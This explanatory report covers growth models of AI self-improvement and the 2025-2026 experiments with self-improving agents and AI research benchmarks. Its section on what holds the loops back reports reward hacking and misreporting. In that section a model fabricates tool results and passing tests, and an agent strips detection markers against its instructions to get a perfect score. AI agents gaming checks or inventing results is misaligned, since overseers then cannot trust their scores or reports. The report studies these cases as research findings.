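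The simple model has a serious limitation because $A$ measures efficiency, not intelligence. A company could run vast numbers of AI researchers without any of them being more intelligent than before. Ord calls this a labour explosion and suggests it may be a lower bound on what could happen, since the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

### When experiments need computing power

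AI systems that do research need chips for their experiments as well as chips to run on. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs for released models, and the rest went to experiments and other training.

Let $C$ be the computing power available for experiments and $L$ the research labour. One way to combine them into a single research input, $F$, is

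$$F = \left(\frac{0.5}{C} + \frac{0.5}{L}\right)^{-1}$$

If $C$ and $L$ both start at 1, $F$ is also 1. Ten times as much labour raises $F$ to about 1.8. Even unlimited labour can only raise it to 2, because $0.5/L$ approaches zero while $0.5/C$ stays at 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the growth rate of software could then rise by at most a factor of $2^{0.6}$, or about 1.5, before harder problems began to lower it.

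The ceiling is so low because the formula makes it difficult to replace experiments with thought. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which is 0.5 in the formula above. A more general version is

$$F = \left(0.5\,C^{\rho} + 0.5\,L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

When $\sigma$ is exactly 1, this becomes $F = \sqrt{CL}$. If $C$ stays at 1, the results are as follows:

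| $\sigma$ | $F$ with 100 times the labour | $F$ with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 30 | No ceiling |

Substituting labour for chips would be easier if AI researchers could choose more informative experiments, learn as much from smaller ones or catch mistakes before running them. At $\sigma = 1$ or above, enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of chips, so there is no ceiling.

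Removing the ceiling doesn't guarantee acceleration. At $\sigma = 1$, the research input grows as the square root of labour, so a $\lambda$ of 0.6 has the same effect as one of 0.3. Growth slows because this is below a $\beta$ of 0.5. At $\sigma = 2$, labour eventually provides nearly all of the research input, so the original condition, $r > 1$, applies again.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate $\sigma$ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They fitted two versions of the model and got conflicting results. Labour can readily replace computing power in one version but hardly at all in the other, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. The compute bottleneck may be mild if small experiments reliably predict how large models will behave,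 but it could stop an explosion if researchers can only test ideas at full scale.

Computing power for training is another possible bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs, but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Better algorithms may therefore help little until a company has enough chips to use them. However, companies kept buying more chips, which may be why researchers found algorithms that work best at large scale. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers might look for different algorithms.

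### Estimates from 2026

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) objects that the simple model lets quantity make up for any lack of quality. The model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the amount of research that AI gets out of a given amount of computing power, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

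Efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly enough for acceleration to sustain itself. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow overall progress. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

His model allows for a less severe version of Thorstad's bottleneck. Suppose AI can do 90% of research tasks and people concentrate on the rest. If no task can make up for another ($\sigma = 0$), unlimited AI labour raises research output only tenfold, as in Thorstad's example. With Tadepalli's main estimate of $\sigma = 0.61$, the limit is more than 360-fold, and it rises further as AI learns to do more of the remaining tasks.

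For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates the returns by dividing the growth rate of AI efficiency by the growth rate of research labour. In recent years efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold a year and research labour about 2.4-fold. On the continuous scale that economists use, this gives

$$r_E = \frac{0.92}{0.86} \approx 1.07$$

Nobody has a complete list of research tasks, so he estimates capability from METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He combines them with data on how long people take to do METR's test tasks. By his estimate, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After removing the part of this progress that came from more training computation, he gets returns of 3.45 for capability, far above the threshold of 1.

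He then ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values. Acceleration sustained itself in 49% of them, although he warns that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, since the data are too poor to estimate that probability. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. Acceleration never sustained itself in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it did in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

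Estimates of $r$ also vary across the earlier studies that Tadepalli collects, with central values from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. For chess and computer vision, the ranges extend both above and below 1. All these figures describe research that people mostly did, and AIs doing research might have different strengths. Tadepalli's own model also leaves out computing power for experiments and training, so his results don't show whether a shortage of chips would prevent an explosion.

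Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already contributes enough for acceleration to sustain itself. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

$$\text{returns to research} \times \text{effect of capability on research effort} \times \text{effect of algorithms on capability} > 1$$

They put the first at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each been growing roughly threefold a year. For the third, they use Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The condition then holds if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%. At that rate, 4.5 points roughly double research effort, which is enough to produce the next doubling of efficiency.

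The actual figure seems to have been lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for skilled engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by only about half, so self-improvement would gradually run out if outside inputs stopped growing.

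That conclusion depends on uncertain figures. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year. If that is right and their other figures stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, which the 9% effect already exceeds. However, they think the fourfold gain in productivity is very likely an overestimate. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assumed, because companies have begun to use far more computing power to run AI researchers, and that would raise the threshold. But the 9% is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect has been growing, so the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did.

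These results are compatible with Tadepalli's. Both papers put the returns to research close to 1. Cunningham and colleagues find that AI probably didn't yet add enough to research effort, and Tadepalli finds that it eventually might if recent trends continue. METR, where two of the paper's contributors work, says the evidence for any particular bottleneck isn't overwhelming and a long and rapid acceleration remains possible.

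### Acceleration without a singularity

Acceleration need not be self-sustaining, since a company can speed up its progress by hiring people and buying chips. A finite-time singularity is much more extreme than acceleration of either kind, self-sustaining or not, because capabilities would pass every finite level before a particular date. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for a singularity, a narrower meaning than usual.

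The simple growth model makes self-sustaining acceleration and a singularity look inseparable. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.5$, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, infinitely many fit into 15 years. Ord shows that this result comes from the particular formula. If the model is instead

$$\dot A = A \log A$$

growth eventually becomes faster than any exponential, yet $A$ is still finite on every date. Growth could follow this pattern if each AI researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers.

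The formulas also treat improvement as continuous, but a company has to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time". If every generation takes at least a month, there can be at most 120 in ten years. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so there can be no singularity.

A singularity requires generation times to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. Generations of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/4 year and so on would take two years in total, but generations of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on would take forever, because their sum grows without limit. Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An agent may be able to rewrite its harness in seconds, but he expects these gains to run out quickly if nothing else improves.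 Designing better training takes months, and replacing the most advanced chip-making technology can take decades.

He considers the following course plausible:

1. Human researchers improve AI at a roughly exponential rate.
2. AI takes over more of the research and shortens each generation, so the growth rate rises.
3. Generation times stop shrinking, and growth settles at a much faster exponential rate.
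4. Progress levels off as AI approaches some limit.

The limit on self-improvement might be the most that any intelligence can do, but it could be much lower. AI might first reach the limits of neural networks, silicon chips or the available data. An intelligence explosion could therefore stop well short of the nearly all-knowing machine that some people assume it would produce.

Burtsev's model also implies a limit on speed. Once research is fast enough in the model, the effect of an extra improvement can grow by at most a factor of $\mathcal{R}$ in each development cycle. With $\mathcal{R} = 1.2$ and a six-month cycle, the effect can grow by at most 44% a year. Hiring more researchers or buying more chips doesn't remove this limit, but shortening the cycle would raise it.

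Self-amplification may also be temporary. As the easier discoveries run out, $\mathcal{R}$ can fall below 1 again until a new approach makes more of them available. Cunningham and colleagues describe several ways for a growth spurt to end. For example, if the code that runs on a chip is already at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. AI may also speed up one part of model training until other parts, which it can't improve, account for nearly all the cost.

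Burtsev illustrates the range of outcomes with invented values. Without feedback from AI to research, AI reaches roughly human ability after 24 years and far greater ability after 96. With feedback too weak to amplify itself, it takes about 21 and 74 years. In his most extreme case, AI reaches both levels within five years, less than six months apart. These examples show that weak feedback can bring far greater ability decades sooner, and that strong feedback may leave very little time between the two levels. They aren't forecasts, because nobody has measured the quantities that produce the figures.

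Looking at one company at a time could miss a self-amplifying loop, because companies copy one another's methods. Suppose two companies each have an $\mathcal{R}$ of 0.8, and each also gains 0.3 from the other's improvements. Together they have an $\mathcal{R}$ of 1.1, so progress amplifies itself across the industry, although it would not at either company alone.

A loop might also improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think near-term acceleration is more likely for tasks that are easy to check, such as writing faster code, than for AI's abilities in general. Ord notes that even an infinite time horizon would mean only that a model could do METR's kinds of task with perfect reliability, not that it was infinitely intelligent.

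Progress charts alone can't show whether a loop sustains itself. Fast progress can come from heavy spending, as it did up to 2024. Burtsev adds that a loop that has just passed the threshold may amplify too slowly for anyone to notice. A rising growth rate wouldn't be evidence of a coming singularity either. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would grow faster than any exponential but never become infinite. Burtsev recommends measuring whether gains in AI's research ability are becoming more effective at producing further gains. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report how long each generation takes.

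## Experiments with self-improving systems in 2025 and 2026

The growth models depend on how much one round of improvement helps the next, which is hard to measure in a whole company. It is easier in a small experiment, where researchers can keep every version of a system and test them side by side. By 2025 language models could program well enough to make such experiments worthwhile, and four systems are especially useful examples:

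| System | What changes | What decides whether to keep a change | What stays fixed | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Algorithms, including some used to train AI | A scoring program | The search procedure | Varies with the problem |
| Autoresearch | The code that trains a small language model | The model's prediction error | The agent doing the research | About 100 a night |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent's own harness | Programming benchmarks | The base model and the search procedure | 80 |
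| AIDE² | The harness of a research agent | Scores on hidden data | The base models and the agent that proposes changes | 99 |

### Programs that speed up training

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an agent that searches for better algorithms. As Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* explains, a user gives it a question, a first solution and a way to score solutions. Two of Google's Gemini models then suggest changes to the solution's code. The faster model suggests more ideas, and the stronger one suggests better ones. AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new program, then stores it in a database from which it picks programs for the models to work on next.

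One of the resulting programs sped up an important matrix multiplication in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut the total training time by 1%. If 23% faster means 1.23 times the speed, the multiplication took about 19% less time, so the 1% overall saving implies that it had accounted for only about 5% of the training time. Google would need about 69 successive 1% savings to halve the training time.

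AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models and helped to speed up the training of one. But this doesn't make AlphaEvolve better at designing algorithms unless people use the saved time to train a better model. The saving in labour may matter more. Google DeepMind says that this kind of optimisation now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of experts' work, so a team can attempt more of it. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power, and Google DeepMind (2026) reports that one of its circuit designs is now part of Google's next-generation AI chips.

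In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, released a much simpler loop called autoresearch. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model briefly and measures how well it predicts text it has not seen. The agent keeps the edit if the error falls and undoes it otherwise. A person writes only the instructions, in a text file. In a test of about two days, Karpathy's agent found around 20 edits that reduced the error of a 12-layer model, all of which also improved a 24-layer one.

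Small experiments that predict the results of larger ones would ease the compute bottleneck. This is only a modest test of whether they can, because companies train their largest models with vastly more computation than Karpathy used for either of his.

Neither system improves the part of itself that makes the improvements. AlphaEvolve finds better algorithms, but its search procedure stays the same. The small model that autoresearch trains can't do research, so it never replaces the agent that trains it.

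### One full turn of the Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had an agent rewrite its own code. The name comes from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but they tested changes to the code instead of requiring proof that the changes would help. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) notes that some earlier systems used one agent to do the tasks and a separate agent to improve the first. When a single agent does both, becoming a better programmer may also make it better at its next rewrite.

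The agent started with a simple harness with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rewrite its own code, but the model itself never changed. The researchers scored each version on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in open-source Python software, or on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Both benchmarks use tests hidden from the agent to check whether the code it writes works.

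One of the rounds on SWE-bench produced a better editing tool:

1. The system picked a parent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. OpenAI's o1 model read the records of a task that the parent had failed, including the hidden tests, and proposed one general improvement. In this round it was a more precise way to edit files.
3. The parent made the improvement to its own code. Until then it could change a file only by writing out the whole file again. It replaced that command with one that swaps one piece of text for another, as long as the old text appears exactly once. It also wrote five tests for the new command.
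4. The system tried the new version on 10 tasks to make sure that it could still edit code, and then on more tasks to estimate how good it was.
5. The new version joined the archive, where it could become a parent itself.

Many later versions descended from this one, which the researchers label node 24. They could use the better editing tool on their own code as well as on SWE-bench, so getting better at the task also made them better at improving themselves. AlphaEvolve and autoresearch don't apply their gains to their own code in this way.

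The choice of parent is partly random. If a version solves a share $\alpha$ of its tasks and already has $n$ working offspring, its chance of selection is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n}$$

A version that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working offspring gets a weight of 0.10, while one that solves 40% and has no working offspring gets 0.27. The search therefore often returns to versions that are not the best, in case they lead to better ones.

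After 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench had risen from 20% to 50%, about the same as the best human-designed open-source agent checked by the benchmark's team. On Polyglot, it rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Such a gap is expected, because the highest score among many versions is usually partly due to luck. The SWE-bench scores may be inflated in the same way, since they come from at most 200 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

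Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that helped to develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, has since set up a laboratory for recursive self-improvement. Its plan has four phases:

1. Build models designed from the start to work as agents.
2. Use them to automate scientific research from start to finish.
3. Have agents write, test and verify the code of their own underlying models.
4. Make the results available to countries and institutions without huge computing clusters.

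Sakana calls the third phase "Recursive Self-Improvement", but it also counts its earlier systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, as research on recursive self-improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine does not change its base model, so it falls short of the third phase. Sakana also wants its loops to use little computing power, because Japan has far fewer chips than the largest American and Chinese companies. It cites its system ShinkaEvolve, which needed only 150 attempts to solve a difficult optimisation problem. If loops that improve base models could use computing power as efficiently, a shortage of chips would slow self-improvement less than some of the growth models imply. But training a base model takes much more computing power than testing a short program.

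### AIDE² and two years of human tuning

In July 2026 the company Weco AI announced AIDE², a system that improves an agent for AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as two nested loops. In the inner loop, an agent works on a task, such as training a model to reach a target, within a fixed spending limit. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the inner agent's code. If the rewritten agent scores higher than all earlier versions, the outer agent edits that version next.

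The grade of an agent is its average score over $T$ tasks:

$$\text{grade} = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_T}{T}$$

Each $s$ is the score of the solution the agent submits for one task, measured on data the agent cannot see. While it works, the agent sees only a separate public score. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the best agent so far on the public score. Without the hidden data, the loop could have accepted many changes that didn't help.

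In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and AIDE² kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by Weco's own research agent, which people had developed over two years. Two further runs also produced improvements but kept only two and four rewrites.

The final agent differs from the original mainly in how it searches and how it keeps track of past work. The original always worked on its best solution so far, while the final version sorts solutions by five strategies, such as a cautious edit or an aggressive rewrite, and divides its effort between strategies that have done well and ones it has seldom tried. The final version also replaces the full history of its work in its main prompts with a short summary. On two benchmarks, this made prompts about 50 times shorter by the end of a run and left more of the budget for new attempts.

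Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the search. Versions 47 and 85 take their numbers from the steps that produced them, and higher scores are better:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Version 47 | Version 85 | Weco's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests (ALE-Bench) | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| Machine-learning competitions (MLE-Bench) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
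| Weather simulation (WeatherBench 2) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |
| Machine-learning research code (FML-Bench) | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 19.7% ± 1.2 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |

The improvement over the starting agent is convincing because it carried over to tasks as unfamiliar as weather simulation. Version 85 also clearly beat Weco's own agent on the programming contests. Its lead on the machine-learning competitions is about the size of the margin of error, and the two agents are level on the research code. Its lead on the weather task is large, but each agent had only three attempts.

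Three facts make the comparison with two years of human tuning less dramatic. The stripped-down agent that AIDE² started from did as well as Weco's own agent on the programming contests, so the two years of work had brought no measurable advantage there. Weco's agent also proposed the rewrites, so the eight days of automatic work built on the two years of human work. Finally, a company's engineers have to write code that other people can maintain, whereas Srikanth and colleagues say that the new agents are complex and that it is unclear which of their parts matter.

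### What holds the loops back

The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² improve the harness but don't change the base model. How much this helps depends on the model and the task. The best harness from the SWE-bench search raised the SWE-bench score of a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19% to 59.5%. The best harness from the Polyglot search raised the same model's Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. On the programming contests, Google's small Gemini 3 Flash model with version 85's harness beat the much stronger Claude Fable 5 with the original harness, but on the machine-learning competitions the new harness made no clear difference to Fable 5's results.

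A good harness can make up for a weaker model on some tasks, but a stronger model may make some of the harness unnecessary. The agent could improve further if it also rewrote the code that trains its base model. Zhang and colleagues left that for later because it would take much more computing power.

All four systems also need tasks that a program can score. AlphaEvolve applies only to problems whose solutions are algorithms that a program can check. A researcher quoted by Der Spiegel (2026) warns that a loop may stop after its first round if the AI cannot tell whether its output is good. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which addresses this problem by improving the evaluators along with the agents. The system's developers call the work preliminary. If the evaluator changes, scores may rise only because the test has become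 easier, so the researchers still need a fixed test to compare versions from different rounds.

Even a program's score can mislead, because an agent may raise it without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues found a clear case when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to correct a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which sometimes made up the results of tools it had never run. It once reported that six tests had passed when it hadn't run any. The harness marked each real use of a tool, and the researchers detected invented ones by looking for imitations of those markers in the model's text. One version of the agent earned a perfect score of 2 after two self-edits by removing the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. The best version that didn't cheat scored 1.67.

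Hiding from the agents the code that detected invented results made reward hacking less common but did not prevent it.

AIDE² provides more encouraging evidence. Srikanth and colleagues asked its agents to speed up small routines that run on graphics processors, then put the routines into real training programs. They counted a case as reward hacking if a routine ran faster on its own but lost more than half of that gain, or crashed, in those programs. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for version 85, compared with 39% for Weco's own agent. There were only 38 cases, so the difference between version 85 and Weco's agent is about three cases. The improvement over the starting agent is larger, but version 85 still reward-hacked in about a third of cases.

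One of AIDE²'s changes affected the scoring. A scoring program crashed on every test case whenever a single case failed, and the loop produced a patch that prevented this. The patch helped and may account for part of version 85's higher grade. But an agent that can repair its own test may also be able to weaken it, so people need to review such changes. Sakana AI has seen problems in its own systems, including agents that get around their constraints and self-edits that pass benchmarks but fail in practice.

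Self-improvement loops can also run out of variety if they always build on the current best version, because they soon produce many slight variations on one idea. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, always building the next version from the highest scorer reduced the final SWE-bench score from 50% to 39.7%. Keeping only the latest working version reduced it to 23%, because one bad edit could harm every later version. Preserving variety means spending money on versions that mostly don't lead to improvements.

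Cost is already a serious limit. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. Most of the expense in such experiments comes from testing new versions, and small gains are the most expensive to confirm. If a version solves a share $p$ of $n$ tasks, the standard error of its score is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points for 200 tasks, and reducing it to one point takes 2,500 tasks. Zhang and colleagues paid about $350 to test a version on 60 SWE-bench tasks, so 2,500 would cost nearly $15,000 for each version. If improvements get smaller as a loop goes on, telling real improvements from chance gains gets much more expensive. A chance gain can also misdirect the rest of the search, because later versions build on it.

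### Better performing and better improving

Liu and colleagues use "improver" for everything in a self-improvement loop that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. A rising score shows that the loop is producing better agents, but not that the improver itself has become better. To test that, researchers have to compare the improver directly with its predecessor.

Let $G(I, a, b)$ be the average gain on hidden tasks when an improver $I$ works on an agent $a$ with a budget $b$. A new improver is better than the old one if

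$$G(I_{\text{new}}, a, b) > G(I_{\text{old}}, a, b)$$

Besides having equal budgets, both improvers must start from the same agent, because a weak agent is usually easier to improve than a strong one.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey from July 2026, describes a cheaper measure called metaproductivity. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) traces it to the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor of the Darwin Gödel Machine that judges an agent by its whole line of descendants. In outline, the measure is

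$$\frac{\text{tests passed by the agent and its descendants}}{\text{tests taken by the agent and its descendants}}$$

Suppose one agent passes 40% of its tests and its lineage passes 30%, while another passes 35% and its lineage passes 50%. The second agent would be the better parent, although it performs worse itself. Metaproductivity is useful for guiding a search because it needs no separate experiment. It is weaker evidence that an agent is good at improving agents, since its descendants may do well because they inherited good code.

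The Darwin Gödel Machine provides some direct evidence that an agent's improvements to its own tools seem to help with later edits. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the edits, so the improver never got better. It reached 39% on SWE-bench and 28% on Polyglot, compared with 50% and 38% when each version edited itself. Self-editing versions also produced working offspring 51% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the original agent. But the self-editing run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while the other cost about $10,000. One comparison also can't show whether the advantage would keep growing.

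In AIDE²'s eight-day run, Weco's own agent proposed every rewrite, so the improver never changed. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment, the ignition test, in which they had version 47 rewrite agents and compared it with Weco's agent, with three runs of 50 steps each. Both started by rewriting version 47. The average final grade was 0.780 with version 47 as the improver and 0.782 with Weco's agent. Version 47 got close to its final grade in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for Weco's agent, but the runs varied too much to show that it was faster. More runs would have been too expensive.

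None of the four systems showed faster improvement in later rounds than in earlier ones. AIDE² accepted its first two rewrites within six steps and needed another 79 steps for the remaining five. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept improving for longer when it edited itself than when the original agent made the edits, but Zhang and colleagues report only that progress continued, not that it accelerated. According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), Weco said in its announcement that it was "not near an intelligence explosion with the current system".

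## Tests of AI systems on AI research

The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² always had a score to improve. People who develop AI often have no such score and must decide for themselves what to measure, which results to believe and when to give up. An AI system would also have to make these decisions before it could replace them, so researchers have begun to test AI on open questions as well as narrowly specified tasks.

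### RE-Bench and time horizons

METR released an early test, RE-Bench, in 2024. It has seven automatically scored machine-learning problems. METR had 61 experts attempt them under the same conditions as AI agents. With two hours for each problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the agents. The agents found the easy gains quickly but made poor use of extra time.

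METR has since concentrated on time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time $t$, the probability that the agent completes it is roughly

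$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time, and $k$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If $k$ is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as $h$, so a model with a 12-hour horizon would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of up to three hours. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

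Anthropic and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, give these figures from METR for Claude models:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | About 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 1.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

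The figures for the latest models are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do most of the tasks and few were hard enough to show the limit of its ability. METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more, and METR (2026) noted in March that none took over 30 hours. METR therefore warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on what the model could do.

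The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether METR used more skilled people on harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

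Equal steps on METR's chart are not equal increases in difficulty, however. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Claude models made the easier gain between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the growth since then is, if anything, more impressive than it looks on the chart.

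The more serious limitation is that METR's tasks are tidier than most research. Each one is self-contained and has clear instructions and a result that a program can check. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does their employees' real work. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from the models' scores on a capabilities index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, or from employees giving models tasks that nobody could have completed as described. Even so, a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks does not mean that a model can do 12 hours of a researcher's ordinary work.

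*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents a new version of METR's tests, released in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

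### Speeding up training code

Anthropic runs the same small research exercise on every model it releases. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It can rewrite and time the code repeatedly. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

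This is strong evidence that the model is better than a person with one working day, but it doesn't show how far a person could get in a month. Anthropic also warns that the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, so the result is no reason to expect a real model to train 52 times as fast. When AlphaEvolve worked on code that Google was already using to train Gemini, it cut the training time by 1%.

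METR has seen similar progress on an exercise based on the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, before its release, and judged it substantially more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, largely because of its result on this exercise. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

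Stronger models also help people with this kind of work. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) reports a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The experiment compared only these two models, so it can't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

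### Weak-to-strong supervision

In April 2026 Anthropic published a project that gave AI agents much more freedom. Agents running on Claude studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are. The agents worked in parallel, proposing hypotheses, designing and running experiments, and sharing their findings with each other.

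Anthropic measured success on a scale between two reference points. The floor is how well the weak supervisor does by itself, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, and the agents recovered 97%. If the gap ran from 60 to 80 points, for example, the researchers would have reached about 65 and the agents about 79.

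The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computation. Two people each working a 40-hour week would have worked about 80 hours, so the agents had roughly ten times as long. The extra time makes the result less impressive as a comparison of skill. It matters less to a company that wants the answer, because the company can start more agents far more easily than it can hire more researchers.

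People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The transfer may have been poor because agents that test many ideas against one score tend to find a method that suits the particular models and data in the experiment. An experienced researcher might have asked early on whether a method was likely to work on larger models, but the agents' score did not depend on this. Poor transfer like this would also worsen the compute bottleneck.

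### Choosing the next step

Anthropic also tried to test research judgement directly. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour that delayed the solution. It then showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked them to propose a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

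Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Each figure is based on 129 moments and has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

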